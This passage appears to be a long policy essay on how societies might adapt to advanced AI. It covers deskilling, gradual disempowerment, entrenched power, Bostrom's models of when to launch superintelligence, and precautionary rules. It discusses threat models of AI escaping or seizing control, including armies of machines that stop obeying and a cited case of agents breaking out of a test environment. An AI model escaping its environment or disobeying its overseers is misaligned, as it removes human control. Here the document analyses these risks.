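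*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70 percent of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while only 9 percent said it had risen. 77 percent felt less motivated to do research, and 76 percent expected more difficulty getting a permanent post. More respondents disliked using AI for research (55 percent) than liked it (31 percent). Yet about 17 percent were spending $200 a month of their own money on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, mostly for fear of falling behind, according to 凤凰网.

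The students answered before November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. A computer has checked every line, but people don't yet understand how the proof works, and only those with enough training will be able to try.

The survey measures discouragement, and the exodus it suggests is a projection. Worried people had more reason to answer the questionnaire and pass it on. Romero, who thinks the results show a dying field, concedes that students may become more hopeful once the situation settles and may not act as they now expect to.

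People who stay in a profession may also lose skills by relying on AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the introduction to 22.4 percent after it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

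*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised mathematics with a chatbot did 48 percent better than their classmates during practice, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the loss, so the harm depended on the tool's design.

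Losing a skill that nobody needs does no harm. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) proposes letting AI take over a task unless doing it teaches people something they need, in which case schools and employers should redesign the work so that people still learn. This rule makes sense for doctors, who must cope when the software fails or misses something.

Books alone can't always restore a skill once people stop passing it on. In the 2000s the American nuclear weapons programme needed Fogbank, a secret material it had made in the 1980s, but it had kept few records and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The programme eventually succeeded in making it again, but this took years and tens of millions of dollars. Replacing people takes longer when a whole profession has shrunk. A mathematician who finishes training at thirty can teach until seventy, so plenty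 of teachers remain after a ten-year gap in recruitment but hardly any after a forty-year gap.

AI could help close a gap in mathematical expertise, because a model that can prove a hard theorem may also be able to teach it. Expertise therefore looks recoverable as long as enough people want to learn, but whether they need to depends on what mathematics is for. Someone who only wants true theorems could accept AI as a full replacement for mathematicians. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) rejects that idea because he regards mathematics as a human practice by definition. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) calls AI a fantastic tool for someone at his career stage, but wants mathematicians to work out how to protect what could otherwise be "irreversibly destroyed".

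### Human influence over institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any machine seizing it. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
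3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, since companies can use wealth to shape laws that make them wealthier.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

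Much of the argument depends on premise 2. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers became more responsive because they needed their subjects' taxes and military service. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments educated their people to promote growth and democracy followed within two generations. But pensioners do little paid work and are among the best-served voters in rich democracies, so votes can protect people whose labour isn't needed. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that every government so far has needed at least some of its citizens to work.

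The main evidence against premise 3 is that workers have received around 60 percent of American national income for over a century, despite electricity and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the harder thinking, which AI may take over too. In their simple model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not refute their argument, so the premise is hard to test before it is too late.

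Job figures may also be a poor guide to how much influence people have. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with independent machines, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams win but their human members mostly accept what the AI suggests, important work could drift away from human values while the number of jobs stays the same.

People without wages could live on shares in AI companies or on an income from the state. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but say that people might then be comfortable but have little influence. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares a country whose people live this way to states that live on oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway has a lot of oil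 and a responsive government, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil. This supports the paper's more modest advice to pass the tax before governments stop needing their citizens.

Premise 4 has some support from social media, where software that maximises attention has learned to promote addictive material. People can change by law what such software is rewarded for, but premise 5 gives a reason to doubt that they will. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality people organise, as the American votes against data centres showed. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and countries that resist AI to lose to those that don't, but this answer is weaker if voters everywhere object at about the same time. However, Jedlička also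 thinks that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause major conflict before it arrives.

Premise 6 leads to an irrecoverable loss only if people can't take their influence back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this explicit by requiring that people lose their influence and permanently have no realistic way to restore it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests this could happen if officials delegate decisions because human discussion seems slow, lose the ability to make those decisions, and can then no longer challenge the machines. The early steps are plausible, but the paper asserts the last one without showing it. A country whose officials have forgotten how to run the tax office can hire people to learn again, unless the machines or their owners can stop it. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a conjecture,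 though some parts of it, such as delegating decisions to AI, are already happening.

### Power that nobody can remove

In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and ordered special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The soldiers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might disobey, and AI could free them from that dependence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators with machines that are faster and perhaps cheaper, and asks whether AI that controls weapons could allow for such disobedience. It suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its enemies keep humans in command.

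AI already helps some governments to prevent protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local authorities in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. The study is evidence that AI can strengthen an existing regime, but not that it can make one permanent.

A company might become hard to remove if it used its best AI to build the next one before its rivals could catch up. Faster progress would make this more likely. If AI's abilities, on some suitable measure, double every year, a company six months ahead has models about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals'. If they grow tenfold a year, the same six-month lead makes its models more than three times as capable.

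So far no AI company has kept a decisive lead for long, and governments have broken up monopolies before. Standard Oil once refined about 90 percent of America's oil, and the Supreme Court ordered it split into 34 companies in 1911. A government could do the same to an AI company as long as it could function without that company's models, but if the government's army and tax office ran on them, the company might be able to refuse to be broken up.

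AI-assisted repression already happens, but a regime or monopoly that nobody can remove is still hypothetical. Most entrenched power can be removed as long as someone outside it, such as a foreign state, a court or an army of human soldiers, has the means to resist. Slowing AI could also entrench power if governments allowed only a few approved companies to build it.

### Why societies might cope

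History is the best reason to expect recovery. In 1900 about two in five American workers farmed, and fewer than one in fifty do today, yet the rest found other work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that employment continued and real wages rose during earlier waves of new technology. Around 1920, the telephone company AT&T began replacing operators with automatic exchanges, which eliminated one of the most common jobs for young American women. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that young women who entered the labour market afterwards were just as likely to have jobs, often as secretaries or in restaurants. But ten years later, the displaced operators were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs or out of work.

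So far, the American evidence on AI shows the opposite pattern, with newcomers losing ground and experienced workers keeping their jobs. That gives some reason for hope, because young people can usually change direction more easily. But AT&T converted its exchanges city by city over several decades, and the new equipment could not do other jobs, such as secretarial work. AI may spread faster and also take over the jobs that young people would otherwise move into.

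A society can also recover even if the people who were hurt do not. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Wages later grew quickly, but by then many handloom weavers had died poor.

Growth can pay for repair. An economy that grows by 5 percent a year instead of 2 is a third larger after ten years. A tenth of the extra output would be about 2.5 percent of national income, more than nearly any government now spends on retraining and job-search help. But the money may not reach the people who need it. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that American factory towns hit by Chinese imports still had depressed employment in 2019, almost a decade after the surge had levelled off. The country could easily have afforded to do more for them. If AI also weakens workers'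 political influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the winners will be under even less pressure to share.

Accelerationists can also argue that people will have time to adjust because institutions adopt AI slowly. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees. About 67 percent used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those users, roughly a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. The main obstacle to using it more, cited by 38 percent, was that they couldn't think of enough uses for it. The firms did expect larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment.

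Slow adoption protects people less than these figures suggest, because people act on what they expect. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take, and students stop preparing for those jobs. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. The young mathematicians may be an early example, since many are thinking of leaving even though no university has replaced its professors with AI.

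### Adapting faster

If the harm depends on how far change outpaces adaptation, people can reduce it by adapting faster as well as by slowing the change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for faster adaptation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. "Resilience, the most neglected component today, must become central," they write, and they regard making AI itself safe as only one part of the defence.

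Kapoor and colleagues disagree with AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics share this expectation and therefore focus on slowing the technology. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, such as opponents of self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They accept that clinical trials may delay cures more than a lack of new drugs does, but see this as a reason to ask how to make trials faster. They grant that slowing down can provide valuable time, and object only when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

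In the model of the gap, v ÷ a, doubling the speed of adaptation helps as much as halving the speed of change, and does not delay cures. That makes resilience attractive to both sides. A government could pay for traineeships, for instance, and hospitals could have doctors work regularly without AI to stay in practice. Public agencies could buy models from more than one company and keep enough skilled staff to run essential services by hand.

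But institutions also take time to reform. Training a teacher or passing a law can take years, while AI companies now release several new models in one year. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that new models change little until people use them. They also doubt that AI can yet take over research. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, resilience may be enough to deal with most of the damage to jobs and skills. But governments will also need to slow AI down if it begins to improve itself much faster than people can reorganise.

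Some protections also have to be in place before the damage occurs. If a legislature finds in 2036 that the country has too few engineers, it can still pay to train more over time. But it may have no way to regain control of an army of machines that has stopped obeying it.

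## What delay costs, in lives and in risk

Waiting gives people time to prepare for powerful AI, but it also postpones whatever good the AI would have done, and people die in the meantime. Philosophers and economists have tried to calculate how long to wait. Their answers range from launching superintelligence immediately to waiting more than a century, and most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

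### Why a small risk can outweigh a long delay

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom supposed that our descendants could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. On his most cautious estimate, a hundred trillion potential lives are lost for every second they delay starting.

This looks like a reason to hurry, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so starting a century late wastes a minute fraction of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. If life would go equally well in every later year, a delay is worth accepting when

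length of the delay < cut in the risk of extinction × length of the future.

For a future of a billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to ten million years.

This argument assumes the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never be born. Bostrom already noted in 2003 that speed matters much more on the person-affecting view, because a cure helps only people who are still alive when it arrives.

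The impersonal view has consequences that many people find hard to accept. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that lowering the risk of extinction by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The arithmetic is right if 10<sup>16</sup> people could still be born, but the same reasoning could justify almost any sacrifice by the living. The mathematician Olle Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that he once wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this claim literally.

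### Counting only people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view instead. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. He thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure their diseases and restore the old to youthful health. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a dangerous operation. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that several writers have made, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. Andreessen calls deaths from delay a form of murder, whereas Bostrom weighs them against the risk of building superintelligence.

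His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, life expectancy would be 1,400 years. Let p be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

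which is true for any p below 97 percent. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to one third.

The 97 percent figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful superintelligence had only a 1 percent chance of defeating ageing, and people otherwise lived as long as they do now, success would be worth 53.6 years on average and the break-even risk would fall to 25 percent.

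It also matters who gets the treatment. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one reader suggested that only billionaires might live to 1,400. There are about 3,000 billionaires, so this would raise the world's average life expectancy by less than five hours.

### When to stop waiting

Safety research may make a later launch less dangerous, so Bostrom also works out how long to wait. Here m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly chance of death before the launch, m<sub>1</sub> is the yearly chance of death after a successful launch, and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk p. If k is 0.1, the risk falls by about a tenth each year.

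Waiting brings two gains. The chance of a successful launch rises by kp a year, and success is worth 1/m<sub>1</sub> years of life. People also go on living ordinary lives while they wait, which adds one year for every year of delay. The loss is that each person has a chance m<sub>0</sub> of dying during the year, and so of missing the (1 − p)/m<sub>1</sub> years that a launch would have offered on average. The best moment to launch is when the gains have shrunk to the size of the loss:

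kp/m<sub>1</sub> + 1 = m<sub>0</sub>(1 − p)/m<sub>1</sub>

Multiplying by m<sub>1</sub> and collecting the terms in p gives

p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(k + m<sub>0</sub>).

People should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch once it has fallen that far.

With 40 years of life before the launch and 1,400 after it, m<sub>0</sub> is 1/40 and m<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 50 percent and k is 0.1, people should launch when the risk falls to about 19 percent, which takes 9.5 years. If k is only 0.01, the threshold is 69 percent, which is above the starting risk, so they should launch at once and accept a risk of 50 percent. Slower safety research favors an earlier launch here because the chance of dying before the launch grows faster than the launch gets safer.

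The best date also differs from person to person. With k at 0.1 and a starting risk of 50 percent, an old man with ten years left should want to launch within a month, while a child with seventy years left should want to wait 14 years. Bostrom acknowledges such conflicts and adds that people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose and the most to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would launch earlier. He rejects the opposite view, that people who have lived about seventy years have had a full life and gain little from more. That view would give the young the stronger claim and justify a longer wait. He argues that people mostly tire of old age because of illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

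The simplifying assumption that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year makes an early launch look better than it should. It implies 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come towards the end of that time. With 62 million deaths a year, the threshold drops to between 6 and 7 percent, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50 percent grows to 20 years. Today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, so the best wait is between 9.5 and 20 years.

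### Putting humanity's survival first

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, models when to deploy AGI if the aim is to prevent human extinction. The model combines state risk with step risk. State risk builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition, such as a world full of nuclear weapons. Step risk comes with each advance to a new condition, such as the launch of a superintelligence. Waiting longer exposes humanity to more state risk but gives researchers more time to reduce the step risk.

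Let h be the hazard rate for extinction from everything except the launch. Waiting raises the chance of a safe launch by kp a year, but there is a chance h each year that humanity dies out first and loses the 1 − p chance of success it already had. These are equal when

p = h/(k + h).

Ordinary life before the launch drops out, because it adds almost nothing to the value of a very long future.

If h is 0.1 percent a year and k is 0.1, humanity should launch when the risk falls to about 1 percent, which takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. The table compares this with the rule for people alive now, using the same starting risk throughout. Its figures are worked examples from the simplest version of each rule, not results from Bostrom's paper or Binder's.

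| Rate of safety progress (k) | Counting only people alive now | Putting humanity's survival first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | launch at 5 percent, after 4.8 years | launch at 0.2 percent, after 11 years |
| 0.1 | launch at 19 percent, after 9.5 years | launch at 1 percent, after 39 years |
| 0.01 | launch at once, at 50 percent | launch at 9 percent, after 170 years |

The two views differ most when safety research is slow. In the middle row, launching after 39 years instead of 9.5 raises humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 95 percent. But at today's rate, about 1.8 billion people would die in those extra thirty years, and some of them would have lived if superintelligence had come sooner.

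Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival should not delay transformative AI forever, since a constant hazard eventually leads to extinction. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity.

A bigger worry is that most governments care more about their own survival than about humanity's. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and expects superintelligence to protect it. With k at 0.1, its threshold for launching is a 9 percent risk, while humanity's is 1 percent. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique could then do harm. If the technique cut the risk from 12 to 6 percent, the government might launch when humanity would do better to wait.

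The rule also treats a machine takeover as a total loss, although the machines might build a civilisation of their own. If that civilisation would be worth half as much as ours, the threshold doubles to 2 percent, but the wait shortens only from 39 to 32 years. It would have to be worth about 95 percent as much as ours for the threshold to reach 19 percent.

### Discounting, caution and a late pause

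Bostrom refines his simple rule in several ways, including a discount rate for people who value benefits less the further away they are. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk for a choice between launching now and never launching therefore falls from 97 to 44 percent.

He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which makes people more impatient for it. Finally, he allows for caution, since few people would toss a coin that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. He assumes that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the last, by an amount taken from studies of health choices. The next table gives his results for a starting risk of 50 percent, with each row adding one assumption to those above it.

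| Assumptions | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest rule | wait 9.4 years | launch at once |
| Discounting at 3 percent | wait 11.3 years | wait 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | wait 6.7 years | launch at once |
| Caution about gambling with life | wait 8.4 years | wait 4.4 years |

When safety improves by 10 percent a year, the best wait stays between about seven and eleven years. When safety improves by 1 percent a year, it ranges from zero to three decades. Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the discount rate is quite high. Yet at his middle rate of 3 percent, slow safety progress and a starting risk of 80 percent or more lead to waits of 76 to 97 years.

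These calculations assume that research makes AI safer at a steady pace. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use its abilities to help them. In his examples, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first few months, by 25 percent a year for the next twelve, and then much more slowly. The best plan is usually to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, AGI is ten years away and the starting risk is 50 percent. If people could control the whole schedule, they would do best to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch almost nine years early.

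Amodei offers some support for this idea. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little because the models were too weak. But the advice to hurry depends on the size of the burst, which is a guess. Bostrom's calculation subtracts the safety research that people would have done in the skipped years. It doesn't allow for the chance that a rushed project builds a more dangerous system through careless training or shortcuts, which would leave more risk for the late pause to remove.

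Safety testing can improve on a launch date fixed in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Bostrom supposes that they don't know how dangerous their system is, and that it fails each test with a probability equal to the risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one of his examples, testing raises the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly increases the risk.

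Better medicine from other sources would also make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom calculates that if people expected age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, they could wait fifty years for a safer launch with no more risk of dying first than they now face in ten. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a slowdown is, although it could change his answer by decades. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow, but agreed that faster progress would justify a longer wait.

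### Objections to the surgery comparison

A heart patient risks his own life, but a failed AI launch would kill everybody, including healthy children and people who had never heard of the plan. Häggström therefore thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. In his replies on LessWrong, Bostrom says that anyone can study the likely consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a patient can ask for the odds before deciding. This answers the objection to the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result.

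Other critics object to counting only the living. One argued that this reasoning would have justified every past generation in gambling everything on the faintest chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answers that he treats the person-affecting view as only one member of a "moral parliament", a set of ethical views each given some weight, and that he thinks it is useful to work out what each implies. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

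Häggström calls the restriction a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless advice that others draw from the paper. The criticism is partly fair. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy, and he put "existing people" in the subtitle. But he also says without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and a reader who remembers only that sentence will think he proved much more than he did.

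Bostrom's results change a great deal if people care even moderately about the future. Another LessWrong reader rebuilt his simplest model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait grew from eight months to eleven years. Those who waited could still expect to live about 1,000 years. In every case Bostrom had considered, the best launch date moved back by at least four years.

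Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the same discussion that people also care about things beyond the length and quality of their own lives, such as their children's happiness, the world's survival, and living in a world they understand. Häggström suggests asking ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, and expects most of them to find the question absurd. Bostrom replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents, who need superintelligence soon, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. This argument covers living relatives, but not the wish for humanity to carry on. Bostrom says that wish belongs in a study of extinction risk, which he has put off and may never write.

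Another critic replaced the launch with a government that kills 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as in a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, and the survivors could have children, yet almost everybody would call the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that his simplest calculation is meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be worse than letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. Both answers are reasonable, but in giving them he concedes that life expectancy alone can't justify a launch.

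Another objection is that some outcomes are worse than death. If a few people controlled an obedient superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and people who lived for 1,400 years would suffer longer. Bostrom's rule omits this outcome. It could be added as a negative value, and even a small chance of it would lower the break-even risk if the suffering were bad enough.

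Under the simplest rule, recalculating the best launch date every year would not postpone the launch forever, because the threshold stays the same while the risk falls towards it. Officials may still keep postponing it for other reasons. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who always means to enter the cold water in another minute, and he fears that a short pause could become a permanent ban.

### How much risk extra wealth is worth

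AI might also make people much richer, and the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk that would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he supposed that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year people use it. He also assumed that they can stop at any time and keep their gains.

Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption and carries a 1 percent risk of losing everything. People should therefore stop AI when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. In the United States, it is now worth about six times as much, judging by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The multiple rises as people get richer, because extra purchases matter less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they already have matters more.

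How long they should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. The multiple then reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times as high and the total chance of extinction has reached one third. If γ is 2, the same person values an extra dollar only a quarter as much. The multiple then reaches ten after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total chance of extinction is about 4 percent. Economists use both values, so two people who agree about everything AI will do could still disagree about whether to accept a 4 percent or a 33 percent chance of extinction.

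Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose value the way extra purchases do. On the same figures, with γ at 2, even unlimited wealth justifies only about a 14 percent risk in a single gamble, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make anyone. If AI also halved the death rate and so doubled life expectancy, the acceptable risk would rise to 57 percent. Someone who sees AI mainly as a source of wealth should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

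In a 2025 follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones considered paying to make AI safer instead of stopping it. American officials value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. Jones found that under most of his assumptions, countries should spend at least 1 percent of their output every year on reducing the danger from AI, even if they give no weight to future generations.

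Such spending would help both sides if money can speed up safety research. In the first table, raising k from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the best wait from 9.5 years to 4.8 for people alive now, and from 39 years to 11 for humanity's survival. But nobody knows whether five times the progress would take five times the money or a hundred times. Some of the work may need more capable models, or more years of watching how models behave.

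### Hurrying through a dangerous period

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), question whether stopping technological progress would be safe. The world already has nuclear weapons and laboratories that can make dangerous viruses. If progress stopped now, those dangers would remain indefinitely, and sooner or later one of them would probably cause a disaster.

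Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two reasons why faster growth might reduce the total danger. New technology can provide protection, such as better vaccines. People also spend more on safety as they grow richer, for the reason Jones gives. Air pollution, for example, has often risen while a country industrialises and fallen once its people can afford to clean up. If the danger from technology also rises and then falls, faster growth gets the world past the peak sooner.

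This works well for state risk. Suppose the world must pass through a period with a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If the period lasts 60 years, the total chance is 26 percent. If progress goes twice as fast and the period lasts 30 years, it is 14 percent.

Speed doesn't reduce step risk in the same way, because people have to take the same steps whether they move quickly or slowly. If haste makes them careless, each step becomes more dangerous. Suppose the dangerous period ends with the launch of a superintelligence, and after 60 years of careful work that launch carries a 5 percent risk. The world then has a 70 percent chance of getting through both the period and the launch. Hurrying to launch after 30 years improves those odds only if the launch risk is below about 18 percent.

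The argument also depends on superintelligence making the world safer. If superintelligence would keep the peace and stop pandemics, reaching it sooner would end the dangerous period sooner. If it would instead keep producing cheap new weapons, as Nielsen fears, state risk might never fall, and going faster would bring the worst years forward without shortening them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a strong case against freezing technology permanently, but a much weaker one against a short delay to superintelligence. At an annual hazard rate of 0.5 percent, a two-year delay adds only about one percentage point of state risk, which a modest improvement in the safety of the launch would offset.

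### Which inputs drive the disagreement

People who agree on the chance of catastrophe if superintelligence were launched today, the number public debate concentrates on, can still reach opposite conclusions. At the 10 percent chance of extinction that many experts give, with k at 0.1, someone who counts only people alive now should launch at once if we use Bostrom's death rate, or after about four years if we use the real one. Someone who puts humanity's survival first should wait 23 years. At 25 percent, even the person who counts only the living should wait at least two and a half years, longer than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

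The rate of safety progress matters about as much, and nobody has measured it. Amodei thinks researchers can now learn quickly, Scher and colleagues think the work could take decades, and Bostrom expects a burst of progress near the end. If progress is 50 percent a year, waiting a few years is attractive on almost any view. If it is 1 percent, people who count only people alive today would launch at once, while those who put humanity as a whole first would wait for generations.

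Accelerationists usually expect a successful superintelligence to make very long lives widely available soon after its launch. Delay does much less harm if superintelligence brings mainly wealth, or if its cures take decades to reach most patients. A high risk of death from war and pandemics in the meantime is a reason to hurry, while good progress in ordinary medicine is a reason to wait.

Evidence could narrow many of these differences. Laboratories could record how quickly they find and repair faults in each new model, and doctors could estimate how long a new drug would take to reach patients. But even with perfect forecasts, people would still have to decide how much to discount the future, how much risk to take with their lives, and whether someone who may never be born counts as much as someone who is dying now.

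## Precaution and the weighing of uncertain gains against likely damage

Calculating how long to delay AI requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for making decisions without such an estimate. All of them call for protective action against serious or irreversible harm before the harm is proven, but they differ in how much action they require and how much evidence is needed to trigger it.

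The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against that damage. They may still decline to act for other reasons.

In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went further. Their statement, which appears among the Science and Environmental Health Network's *SEHN Statements*, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to a text published by CalEPA (2016), California's environmental agency, the complaint behind this was that the law presumed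 chemicals safe and the public usually had to prove that they were dangerous. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) is stronger still, requiring developers to prove "harmlessness" and leaving out the words "cost-effective".

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel splits every version of the principle into three adjustable parts, which he calls a "tripod": how bad the harm is, how good the evidence is, and what people should do about the harm.

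| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't postpone cost-effective measures for lack of proof |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect partly unproved | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| Sierra Club, 2001 | A potential threat to health or the environment | Almost none | The proponent must prove the activity harmless |

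If we extend the Rio version from the environment to AI, an official can't refuse to fund safety tests merely because nobody has proved that AI could escape human control. But people who expect large gains from AI won't think a ban is cost-effective, so this version still allows fast development. Under the Sierra Club's version, nobody could train a more capable model, because nobody can prove a model harmless before it exists. PauseAI's demand for a guarantee of safety would have much the same effect.

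### Who has to prove what

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that developers who bear the burden of proof would have to show safety only up to some agreed threshold, and it calls the idea that they must prove it beyond all doubt a common misconception. Drug companies already have to run trials before they can sell a drug, but they don't have to prove that it will never hurt a patient.

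The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence, because a company that may sell its product until somebody proves it dangerous has a reason not to investigate. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that critics must offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and developers must supply the information regulators need. For AI, critics could point to the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment, and laboratories would have to open their models to outside evaluators. Sharing the burden seems fairer than placing it all on one side, because laboratories know much more about their models than anyone else does.

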